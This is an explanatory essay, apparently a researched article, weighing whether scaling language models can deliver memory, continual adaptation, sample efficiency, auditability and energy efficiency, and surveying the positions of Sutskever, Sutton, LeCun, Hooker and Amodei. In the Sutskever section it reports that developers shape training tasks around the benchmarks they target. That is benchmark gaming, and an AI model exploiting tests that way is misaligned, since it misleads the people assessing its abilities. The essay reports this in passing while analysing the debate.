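# Whether scaling alone can deliver adaptive, low-data, auditable intelligence

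## What scaling is, and the six properties in dispute

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, training data and training computation while keeping the same basic method. Larger training runs produced most of the past decade's advances, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international panel of experts. The best-known results are large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

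"Scaling alone" is the stronger claim that such increases suffice without a new architecture or learning method. Critics answer that scaling alone will not produce a system that keeps state, perceives a continuous stream, adapts after training, learns from little data, lets outsiders audit it and uses little energy. Defenders reply that a model that has extracted enough structure from enough data will handle most conditions it meets, so these gaps will close or stop mattering. The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new method, which makes the claim harder to test.

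### How developers make and run a large model

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers (also called parameters) that set how strongly each unit in a network influences the others. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which can use information from every earlier token (a word or part of one) when processing each new token, through a mechanism called attention.

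The network's weights start out random. In pretraining, a program feeds the network passages of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of geography without anyone programming them in, because encoding them lowers its prediction error.

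Developers then refine this base model in post-training. Some of that work uses example answers that people wrote, and some uses people's ratings of the model's own answers. The method behind many recent gains is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model generates many attempts at a maths problem with a known solution or a coding task with tests. A checker marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more probable. Dwarkesh Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes this as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computation to generate and check attempts until they have good examples, then train on them. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. Patel says this is why AI companies also buy large numbers of worked examples from human experts in every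 field they care about.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Whether these gains count as scaling is also disputed.

After release the weights stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, notes that a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change the weights. Each reply depends only on those weights and on the context window, the text or other input that the model can use at one time. According to *Using the Messages API*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the standard interface is stateless, so a developer's program has to send the whole conversation again with every new message. A newer option, still in beta, holds the conversation on the server, but the stored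 conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour within a conversation. Given three invoices in a company's house style, it will usually produce a fourth in the same style. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context window.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computation. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure how badly each predicts text that it has not seen, and fit a formula to the results. In words, error falls as a power of model size and as a power of the amount of data, towards a floor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual general form:

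L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. Researchers estimate A, B and the two exponents from experiments.

The exponents are small, which makes improvement expensive. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the size term takes about ten times as many weights. Because the two terms add, developers have to increase weights and data together. A model with too little data gains little from extra weights, and a model too small for its data gains little from more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the computation used to train Gopher, an earlier large model, would have produced a better model with a quarter of the weights and four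 times the text. Chinchilla, a model built on roughly that plan, outperformed Gopher.

"Law" is too strong a word for this curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes give different slopes, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) raises the possibility that the functional form is an artefact of overly constrained fits. More important here, the formula predicts error on held-out data. Data need and energy have some connection with it, since D is data and the computation for training grows roughly with N times D. Statefulness, streaming perception, adaptation and auditability do not appear in it. A smooth curve is good evidence that the next model will predict text better, but any claim that the model will also keep state or adapt needs a different kind of evidence.

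### Six properties, each with a test

Statefulness means carrying information forward from earlier steps or sessions so that it shapes later behaviour. A physiotherapist shows it on a patient's third visit by leaving out the exercise that hurt on the first. A tester can check a machine for it by supplying a fact, ending the session, and later setting a task that depends on the fact without repeating it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes items like this, such as a request to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, and gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten points for long-term memory storage.

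Streaming perception is taking in and acting on continuous input in real time. When rain starts, a driver at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in every half second spent working out what has changed. Ordinary tests of machine vision don't measure this delay, because the picture stays the same while the system processes it. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed a measure, streaming accuracy, that compares the system's output at every instant with the state of the world at that instant, so a precise answer about a scene that has already changed scores badly. Oddly, a system can sometimes reduce its delay by sitting idle, presumably because it then starts on a fresh frame instead of a stale one. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied the idea to cameras on cars and let testers set the input intervals to match the delay of their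 hardware, so a score measures the model and its computer together.

Adaptation means a lasting change in behaviour, after training has ended, in response to experience. For example, a new employee can handle work in the sixth month that would have gone badly in the first week. Adaptation goes beyond statefulness, since an employee can remember that a client dislikes early calls without getting better at handling clients. A fair test measures performance on both a new kind of task and old tasks, before and after a period of experience. The old tasks are included because weights trained on new material tend to lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

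Baseten (2026), which has an interest in the subject because it sells AI infrastructure, explains that the employee is the hard case because an employee's tasks can't all be listed in advance and feedback on any one of them is scarce, whereas a document summariser has a task its makers can describe in advance and thousands of documents to learn from. The test also has to state a time scale. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, point out that biological learning takes anywhere from seconds, when a sense gets used to a stimulus, to years, whereas language models have only a long pretraining phase and a fast phase of use that doesn't change the weights.

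Low data need, or sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given competence. Florida requires learner drivers to complete 50 supervised hours, while the AI model behind Waymo's driverless cars has travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The comparison is loose because Waymo's fleet may have driven more miles than the model needed to learn, and a teenager has had about sixteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the second point, treating those years as the human's pretraining. Anyone measuring data need therefore has to state whether earlier experience counts.

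Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish what a system did, why, and whether the result is right. A well-kept expense claim is auditable: the receipts show what the traveller bought, the policy shows why the firm paid, and anyone can add up the total. To assess a machine's auditability, a tester could ask an outsider to reconstruct a decision from the records, remove the supposed reason from the input to see whether the decision changes, and check the result independently. A system may meet only some of these conditions. For example, a program can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid even if nobody knows how the model found it. Adaptation also makes auditing harder. If a model's weights are fixed, the model in use is the one the testers examined, but the computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that earlier safety tests may no longer hold for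 a model that keeps learning after release.

Energy efficiency is the energy a system spends on a task done to a fixed standard. This includes the electricity for the task itself and a share of the electricity for training, spread over every task the model ever performs. In glasses that translate street signs, a small battery has to power the translations until evening. The training share per task shrinks as more people use the model, so the same model becomes more efficient by this measure.

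### Native and emulated

Much of the dispute is about how a system acquires a property. A property is native if the mechanism by which the system learns or runs supplies it, and emulated if a fixed model reproduces its effects through context, tools or prior training.

Suppose two office assistants answer questions about the same staff handbook, and may give the same answers. One keeps the handbook in its context window and answers from that text. For the other, a second network reads the handbook once and converts it into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, so the handbook no longer needs to be in the window. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) measured the adapter approach on documents of 2,048 tokens. Making the adapter took more compute than reading the document into context, though only slightly more in a lighter version. The finished adapter was several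 times smaller than the working data it replaced and loaded faster, and batches of requests about different documents ran faster with less memory. Keeping the handbook in the window takes less compute for a single question, but the adapter probably takes less over a thousand.

The likeness also has limits. *Internalizer* (2026), which applies the same idea to very large models, reports that with nothing in the context window, its adapted model picked the correct next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, about 22 points better than the unadapted model. That is a good deal of recall, but it leaves too many errors to trust the model with exact details such as the handbook's telephone numbers.

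The adapter is not a clean example of the native kind either. The weights that produce the answer have changed, but the network that generated the adapter is fixed, and reading one handbook does not make it better at reading the next. The distinction is a matter of degree, and people who rely on it should say where they draw the line.

Hendrycks and colleagues define memory strictly. They call workarounds such as using a huge context window in place of stored memory "capability contortions", and argue that these are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Their score of zero for GPT-5 makes sense only by that standard, since chat products already kept notes about their users in separate databases. Such notes can also be misused. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up a stored remark about apples when it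 was irrelevant, although the same post found that Claude ignored the remark and predicts that this sort of memory will keep improving.

Emulations also differ in cost and accuracy. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared sending the full conversation history with every question to storing extracted facts and retrieving a few of them. With histories of about 100,000 tokens, storing facts became cheaper than sending the full history after roughly ten turns. On the benchmark with histories of that length, it answered 49% of questions correctly, while sending the full history answered 82% correctly.

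The two assistants may differ in more than cost. In-context learning probably recombines what a model already represents, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues, while changes to the weights could form new abstractions. If that is right, the two assistants would agree about leave entitlements but differ on material that calls for a new concept. However, the claim about in-context learning is uncertain, and the handbook case does not show whether it is true.

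### Three questions that people run together

Each property raises three questions. Can scale supply it at all, natively or by emulation? Does useful or general intelligence need it? Is scale the cheapest way to get it? A "yes" to any of these leaves the others open, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from answering one and claiming to have answered another.

Patel's essay on data clearly separates whether scaling can deliver a property from whether that property matters. Patel argues that scaling current models cannot reduce their data needs to a human's level, but that this may not matter for common office tasks, because a company trains a model once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions. Patel therefore sides with scaling's critics on the first question and, for those tasks, leans toward its defenders on the second.

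The word "intelligence" is similarly ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a system with 90% of their total score but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Transformer reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models without continual learning (updating weights from new experience without losing old skills) would still have a transformational impact. These positions are compatible because the first is about humanlike general intelligence and the second is about effects on the world. A machine could have those effects without that kind of intelligence.

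The argument is weakest on cost. In the same article, the researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that continued scaling will give something "indistinguishable" from human continual learning "for free". This can only mean free of new research, since training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the power law makes each further cut in error more expensive than the last. An emulation that wastes electricity may still be cheaper if the native version needs ten years of uncertain research. For learning after release, nobody can yet compare the two because the cost of the native version is unknown. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model can learn by updating its weights in use.

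## The case that scale is not enough

Critics of scaling disagree about what to build instead, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. Whether a system has one of the six properties depends on the mechanism by which it learns and runs.
2. Scaling keeps that mechanism and changes only how many weights, how much data and how much computation go into it.
3. So scaling cannot supply a property that the mechanism lacks.

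The case is easiest to make for adaptation. Training stops before release, even if the model is ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text. When a deployed model handles some conditions badly, human experts collect new data, choose a training recipe and build a new model. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) calls this outsourced learning, because the experts do what a child or an animal does for itself.

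A defender can answer that a model trained on enough data will rarely meet such conditions. Dupoux and colleagues doubt this, because real data always contain rare cases that the training set missed and because the world keeps changing. The second reason is stronger. More data slowly reduces the share of rare cases that a model has never seen, but no amount of text written before June contains a customs tariff introduced in June. A model with fixed weights can deal with the new tariff only if somebody puts the rule in its context window. Much of the dispute is about whether that is good enough.

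### In-context learning as a counterexample

In-context learning reveals a gap in the argument above. Developers pretrained language models only to predict the next token, and nobody wrote a mechanism for picking up a new task from a few examples. Yet large models can do this. After seeing three invoices, for example, a model can write another in the same house style. According to the argument, this ability should not have appeared, because the training rule didn't include it.

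In-context learning emerged because training selects a function for the network to compute, and that function can itself be a way of learning. Training on text favors such a function because the first lines of a glossary or quiz show the pattern that the remaining lines follow, so a network that picks up patterns from earlier tokens predicts later ones better. A training rule can therefore produce a property it does not contain, as long as it rewards that property and the network can compute a function that has it.

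For each property, the critics have to show either that no setting of the weights would produce it, or that some settings would but the training data and objective don't favor them. Their general argument doesn't establish either claim, and the difficulty of doing so varies by property.

Energy use is the critics' easiest argument. A transformer's design and size determine how much arithmetic it does per token, and training cannot reduce that amount because it changes only the weights. A larger model of the same design therefore uses more energy per token and takes longer to respond on the same chip, which is a disadvantage in streaming perception. The larger model could still use less energy on a whole task if it needs fewer tokens, so the critics need measurements even for this argument.

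Critics can point to a hard limit on statefulness and adaptation. A model with fixed weights and a finite context window loses whatever leaves the window unless something outside the model has stored it. The training objective is also a poor guide to long-term learning, since it rewards a model for using what came earlier in a passage of text but offers little reward for a skill that takes six months to build. But the memory limit applies only to the model itself, and developers can attach storage to it. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes a similar point, that a system can learn continually without the language model itself doing so.

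Critics of scaling have the hardest time with low-data learning, because a model that picks up a house style from three invoices appears to be doing it. They have to argue that this ability extends only to patterns in the training data, which experiments would need to test.

Some critics reply that in-context learning is not real learning. Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, told The Indian Express that it only adds history to the prompt, without changing the model's weights or persistent behaviour (*Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*). That makes it an emulation of learning, though an emulation may still be good enough.

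In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) accepts that in-context learning emerged as models grew and that scale brought wide coverage of tasks. But Kriuk argues that people still choose the prompts and decide which documents the model should see, and that the network cannot change its own structure. A transformer remains a transformer even when the problem suits a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests). The point about people is fair, though it weakens as models begin to find their own documents. The point about structure is less convincing, since a model with access to a computer can write the decision tree as a program and run it.

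### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), argues that scale is not enough for models to adapt and learn from little data. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he called this the most fundamental problem with them.

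Some of Sutskever's evidence is familiar to anyone who has programmed with a model. When asked to fix a bug, the model introduces a second one, and when told about the second, it brings back the first. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by taking ideas for reinforcement-learning tasks from the tests they want their models to do well on.

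The usual explanation for why people learn so efficiently is that evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He rejects it for maths and coding, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. People still learn them quickly and robustly, so he infers that the explanation is a better general method of learning rather than complicated inherited knowledge.

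I would grant him the better method; what does not follow is that scaling can't find it.

Defenders of scaling can reply, with some force, that evolution presumably found the human method of learning through a long search, and that pretraining is also a long search, which has already produced in-context learning.

Sutskever partly accepts this. He thinks people learn well partly because they have a good value function, an internal sense of how well things are going before the result is known. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately that a turn went badly, whereas a model in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning gets no signal until it has finished the whole task. When Patel asked whether pretraining might supply a value function, Sutskever said that it could, but that this wasn't obvious. He added that anything possible with a value function is also possible without one, only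 more slowly.

The rest of his case is a principle of learning that he says he has views on but cannot discuss, so outsiders cannot assess it. He also mentions that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would count against him because part of the gap would then be a shortage of computation.

SSI aims to build a system that learns on the job. Sutskever describes it as a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor, and he expects a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He says a hundred times more computation would make a difference but would not transform everything. He has a financial interest in this argument, because SSI has a much better chance if ideas matter more than computation. SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion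 a year on experiments alone.

### Sutton and Javed on a world too large for any model

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They call this the big world hypothesis. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), a summary of a talk by Javed, such an agent cannot represent the best policy and must approximate it.

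A model that keeps learning can use its limited weights for the situation it is in, while a fixed model has to spread them over every situation it might meet. Suppose a courier can remember only 200 streets. If she had to choose them permanently, she would pick the busiest streets in the country, but if she can keep learning, she will remember the streets of the town where she is working this month and do far better with the same memory.

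Giving the courier a bigger memory may not solve the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Javed and Sutton's argument that the world becomes more complex as computation becomes more plentiful, presumably because other people and machines use the new computers too. Sutton makes a related point about training on simulated data, quoted in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of…*: "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds."

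*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It models a decision-maker with limited memory who must work out which of N possible states the world is in, as both N and the memory grow. In a "small world", the decision-maker's losses eventually fall. In a "big world", where memory per possible state fails to grow, losses eventually rise despite the larger total memory, under a further technical assumption. Whether scaling helps in this model therefore depends on memory relative to the number of possible states. The theorem does not establish whether tax law or household chores are big worlds in this sense, and defenders of scaling can reasonably bet that many useful jobs are small ones.

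*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ratio by putting the agent inside its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so an agent could be a finite patch of it, always smaller than the whole. The paper scores agents on "interactivity", roughly the ability to keep producing behaviour that is increasingly complex but still predictable from past experience. It concludes that an agent of any size falls short of the best possible score if it stops learning.

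This is less damaging to fixed models than it sounds, because interactivity rewards continued adaptation by definition, which is not the goal of someone who wants a tax return done. Also, only the agent's "internal state" has to keep changing. The paper suggests thinking of this as the weights, but the definition seems loose enough to include notes or a context window. In the paper's experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain their interactivity, while deep networks made only of linear operations sustained more of it as they grew, so size helped the networks that could keep learning.

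Sutton and Javed left another AI company in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which intends to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sutton's NeurIPS abstract for *The Oak Architecture* describes a design in which every component keeps learning and the agent continually forms its own abstractions. Each weight also has its own learned step size, which sets how far one update can move it. If the whole network shared one step size, a value large enough to pick up a new customer's habits quickly may also disturb the weights that encode grammar. Separate step sizes would let the network learn those habits without disturbing the grammar.

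Oak Lab's plan is mainly about adaptation, but it also aims for low data and energy use. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the target as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sutton evidently has no objection to size. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, often cited in favour of scaling, argues that general methods that exploit computation beat hand-built knowledge. But he does object to how the weights learn. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab's business depends on his being right that new methods are needed, and it has yet to show a system close to the target scale.

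### LeCun on prediction in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, objects to what current models predict. With video from a car waiting at a crossing, a system that predicts every pixel of the next frame has to predict where each leaf on each tree will be, which is impossible and useless to the driver. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next frame that can omit the leaves.

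In a simple version, an encoder E turns the visible part of the video, x, into a list of numbers. A second encoder, E′, does the same for the hidden part, y. A predictor P then tries to get from one list to the other, and training reduces the distance between its guess and the true list:

L = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

The error is measured between summaries, so the system is not penalized for ignoring details it cannot predict. But the encoders can learn to output the same numbers for every video, which makes the prediction perfectly accurate but useless. Designers need extra measures to prevent this, such as making E′ a slowly changing copy of E.

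The approach is most relevant to streaming perception and learning from little data. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, a model of this type built by Meta, moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. The objection to token-by-token prediction is weaker for text, because words are already human-made summaries that leave out most of the unpredictable detail.

JEPA alone does not produce a model that adapts after release. For that, Dupoux and colleagues propose three parts. System A learns by observation, as JEPA does. System B learns by acting and observing the results. System M selects, from moment to moment, which kind of learning to use and on what data, which human experts do now. They suggest building these with two nested loops modelled on evolution. In the inner loop, an agent learns over its lifetime. The outer loop improves System M and the starting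 state of the other two. They have not built the system. The outer loop would probably need a great deal of computation, because each of its steps requires a whole lifetime of learning.

LeCun's supporters often add that planning requires a world model, an internal model of how actions change the environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove something close to this in *General agents need world models*. They show that any agent that can generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract that model from the agent's behaviour. But this supports LeCun less than it seems to, because the theorem applies whatever the agent's architecture. A language model that could reach such goals would already have a world model, and the dispute would then be about how accurate that model is and what resources it took to learn.

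### Hooker on learning from interaction

Hooker worked at Google Brain and led research at Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, before founding Adaption Labs. Her claim is the bluntest of the group. She told The Indian Express that "just making the model bigger is done" and that the scaling laws are broken.

The reason she gives in the interview does not quite support this. She doesn't expect any company to quadruple the size of its model in the next year, whereas four years earlier companies did so every year. But even if the scaling law held perfectly, the rising costs it implies would make companies stop quadrupling at some point. Her data on small models that beat much larger ones are better evidence.

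Her disagreement with defenders of scaling is also narrower than the slogan suggests. She disputes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's claim that pretraining still brings worthwhile gains. She agrees with him about reinforcement learning, and adds that it takes far less computation than pretraining and brings larger gains for the computation used. If reinforcement learning counts as scaling, they agree on a good deal.

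Hooker argues for models that adapt, partly to save energy, because she thinks it wasteful to use the same huge model for easy and hard questions. She also argues that one model shipped to billions of people fits none of them well, so users end up doing "acrobatics" to get what they need. This argument against one model for everyone is also the sales pitch of Adaption Labs, which wants a user's feedback to change the model's behaviour in real time. Part of the company's method is to avoid retraining, either by altering the weights without the usual training procedure or by altering the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Altering the decoding strategy leaves the weights unchanged, so by a strict standard it is emulation. This suggests that Hooker cares more about whether the behaviour lasts than about where the change is stored.

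### Jones and Kosowski on the transformer as a local optimum

Llion Jones co-invented the transformer and co-founded Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Adrian Kosowski is the chief scientist of Pathway, a start-up developing a rival architecture. Both describe the transformer as a local optimum, meaning that any small change makes it worse even though a better, very different design exists.

For years engineers have tuned chips, software and training recipes to suit transformers. A new architecture lacks that support, so it usually does worse in early comparisons and then struggles to attract the funding that would improve it. If so, the transformer's record shows that it is the best-developed design, not necessarily the best possible one. Researchers had also spent years refining recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and carry a running state, before the transformer displaced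 them.

Sutskever offers some support. He told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. He also pointed out that testing a new idea can take little compute, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. Patel objected that the transformer did not become the standard design immediately, and that people built on it because it kept working at larger scales. Both can be right, since finding a better architecture may take little compute while convincing others of it takes a lot.

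This version bears most on statefulness, adaptation and auditability of the six properties, because the proposed replacements target those three. Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine gives each artificial neuron a memory of its recent inputs and uses the timing of activity across neurons as part of the computation. In Pathway's Dragon Hatchling, connections between neurons strengthen as the model runs, so they store some of its memory. Pathway also says that only a small share of the neurons is active at any time, which should make it easier to see what the model is doing. Jones and Kosowski both lead companies that would gain if investors began to look beyond the transformer.

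The local-optimum claim implies only that another design might supply the missing properties more cheaply, whereas the general argument implies that a transformer can never have them. The local-optimum claim is hard to test because a fair comparison would require spending roughly as much on the new design as the industry has already spent on the transformer.

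## The case that enough data and compute will do

Defenders of scaling can accept that a better design than the transformer may exist and still think it isn't worth waiting for. Kriuk, who rejects their view, fairly describes its strong form as the claim that large and varied data implicitly contain the structure of general intelligence, and that a big enough model will extract it.

### Structure that tasks share

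Different tasks often need the same skills. A complaint to an airline and a grant application both have to make a claim, order the supporting facts and suit the reader. A network has a limited number of weights, so it predicts both kinds of document better by learning these skills once than by storing each document separately. It can then combine these skills to write a document that was not in its training data, such as an appeal against a grant rejection.

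Suppose a vision model has to recognise ten shapes in ten colours, which makes 100 combinations. If it represents a red circle as one list of numbers for red plus another for circle, it needs only 20 lists instead of 100, and 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to work out the other 81.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested when vision models learn this additive structure. Models learned it when they were trained on a larger share of the possible combinations, and the paper proves that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. More data without more variety did not have the same effect. Extra photographs of red circles, for example, would teach a model little about blue ones. Two large pretrained models, DINO and CLIP, recombined concepts better than chance but imperfectly, so they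 seem to have only partly learned the structure.

Evidence from sequence models is also mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. The model's internal activity came to represent the board. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, but their internal representation of the city was full of nonsensical routes, which might do no harm until a road closes. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has found the right structure.

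### Covering nearly every common task

A model that is bad at recombining what it has learned could still be useful if it rarely had to. If its training covers nearly every common task, few of the situations it is used in will be new.

An example from one of scaling's critics supports the case for scaling. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a net that still has small holes however densely you weave it. His company says that its system, which adds symbolic reasoning to a language model, designed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet based on a butterfly's wing. The Transformer writer and her editor then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, and it produced similar designs that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures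 for decades, so the idea was probably in the training data.

Defenders of scaling also use coverage to answer Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis. They argue that a company selling a model cares about the part of the world its customers ask about, and that customers ask many of the same things. A tax office, for example, gets the same few hundred questions every spring.

### Paying for training once

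In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel reasons that poor data efficiency may not matter in common office tasks, because the one-off cost of training is spread over many uses. He puts the sample efficiency of models in training at about a millionth of a person's. Yet if training costs $500 million and the model serves five billion sessions, it adds only ten cents to the cost of each. Human training can't be shared this way, because every new accountant has to learn bookkeeping separately. On this view, the important thing is how well a model learns within a session, which Patel agrees has been improving with more reinforcement learning.

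The cost of training can be shared only when many users want the same thing. Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and no other customer would pay for that knowledge. If a model needed thousands of examples to acquire it, Patel would bear the whole cost.

Amortisation also gives no reason to keep the weights fixed. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that owners of intelligent robots will copy one that has already learned and let the copies keep learning, instead of paying to retrain from the internet. A system that learns continually could therefore spread its early costs in the same way. In either case, training is not the only cost, since every session also uses electricity.

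### The record of earlier objections

For decades researchers built separate systems for parsing sentences, translating them and answering questions about them, and many thought each problem needed its own theory. Large language models now do all three. Defenders of scaling expect more data and compute to fix weak memory and poor data efficiency too.

The record is good evidence against claims that a particular language task is beyond scaling in principle. It is weaker evidence about the six properties, because the problems that scaling solved were ones for which the internet held enormous amounts of text. According to Transformer, start-ups that want models to understand physical tasks are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

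Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson in his essay "The Bitter Lesson." In his view, they use enormous amounts of computation, but their knowledge comes from what people have written, which is finite and will eventually hold them back. He added that the essay never ruled out sophisticated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation.

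A defender can reply that reinforcement learning now generates data, so models depend less on human text. Sutton and Javed think models still depend on people, because people design the practice tasks. When the interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and correct it. That is a fair point about cost, but a weak objection for a company that can afford the engineers.

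### Amodei on reinforcement learning and memory

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest recent defence of scaling in February 2026. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients: computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and measures that keep the arithmetic stable. Because the list includes breadth, the finding by Uselis and colleagues that variety matters more than volume does not count against his hypothesis.

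Amodei says that reinforcement learning scales just as pretraining did. Companies have reported that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to scores on maths contests. He says Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks.

Amodei also expects the gains from reinforcement learning to spread to new tasks, as the gains from training on text did. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did much better. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is on the same path, from maths contests to code and now to many other tasks. In his account, developers aren't trying to cover every skill with practice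 tasks, just as they never tried to show a model every possible sentence.

Patel put it to him that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. That was not quite right, because *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) had proposed one a few months earlier. With P for the share of tasks the model gets right and C for training computation, it has this form:

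P(C) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

P₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

In the middle of this curve, each tenfold increase in computation adds 41 percentage points of the possible gain, which looks like Amodei's straight line. The next tenfold increase adds only 8. A company could therefore truthfully report steady logarithmic gains shortly before they ran out. The ceiling matters only if a particular training recipe levels off well below 100%, the highest possible score.

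The curve does support Amodei on predictability. When the researchers fitted it to early training, it closely matched the final results. It may be less dependable outside the training tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the accuracy of such forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the field in which they tested the model.

On adaptation, Amodei thinks two things "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre: the knowledge a model gets from training, which is already broader than any person's, and what it can learn within a context window of a million tokens, about as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He said he was not sure and that there might be gaps, but he was certain that the two were enough to produce trillions of dollars in revenue.

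His best evidence is programming. He said engineers using Claude rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the company's code and learn in one sitting what takes a new employee months. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work, and few other jobs have one. Both points seem right. Where a good record exists, reading it may replace much of the learning on the job, but experiments on adaptation are needed to find out how much.

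Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat the same month that he doubted continual learning was necessary. He suggested that leaving it out might help keep AI safe, because every copy of a model with fixed weights is the same agent. Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, and he told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. His company sells models with fixed weights, so he has a commercial reason to think they are enough.

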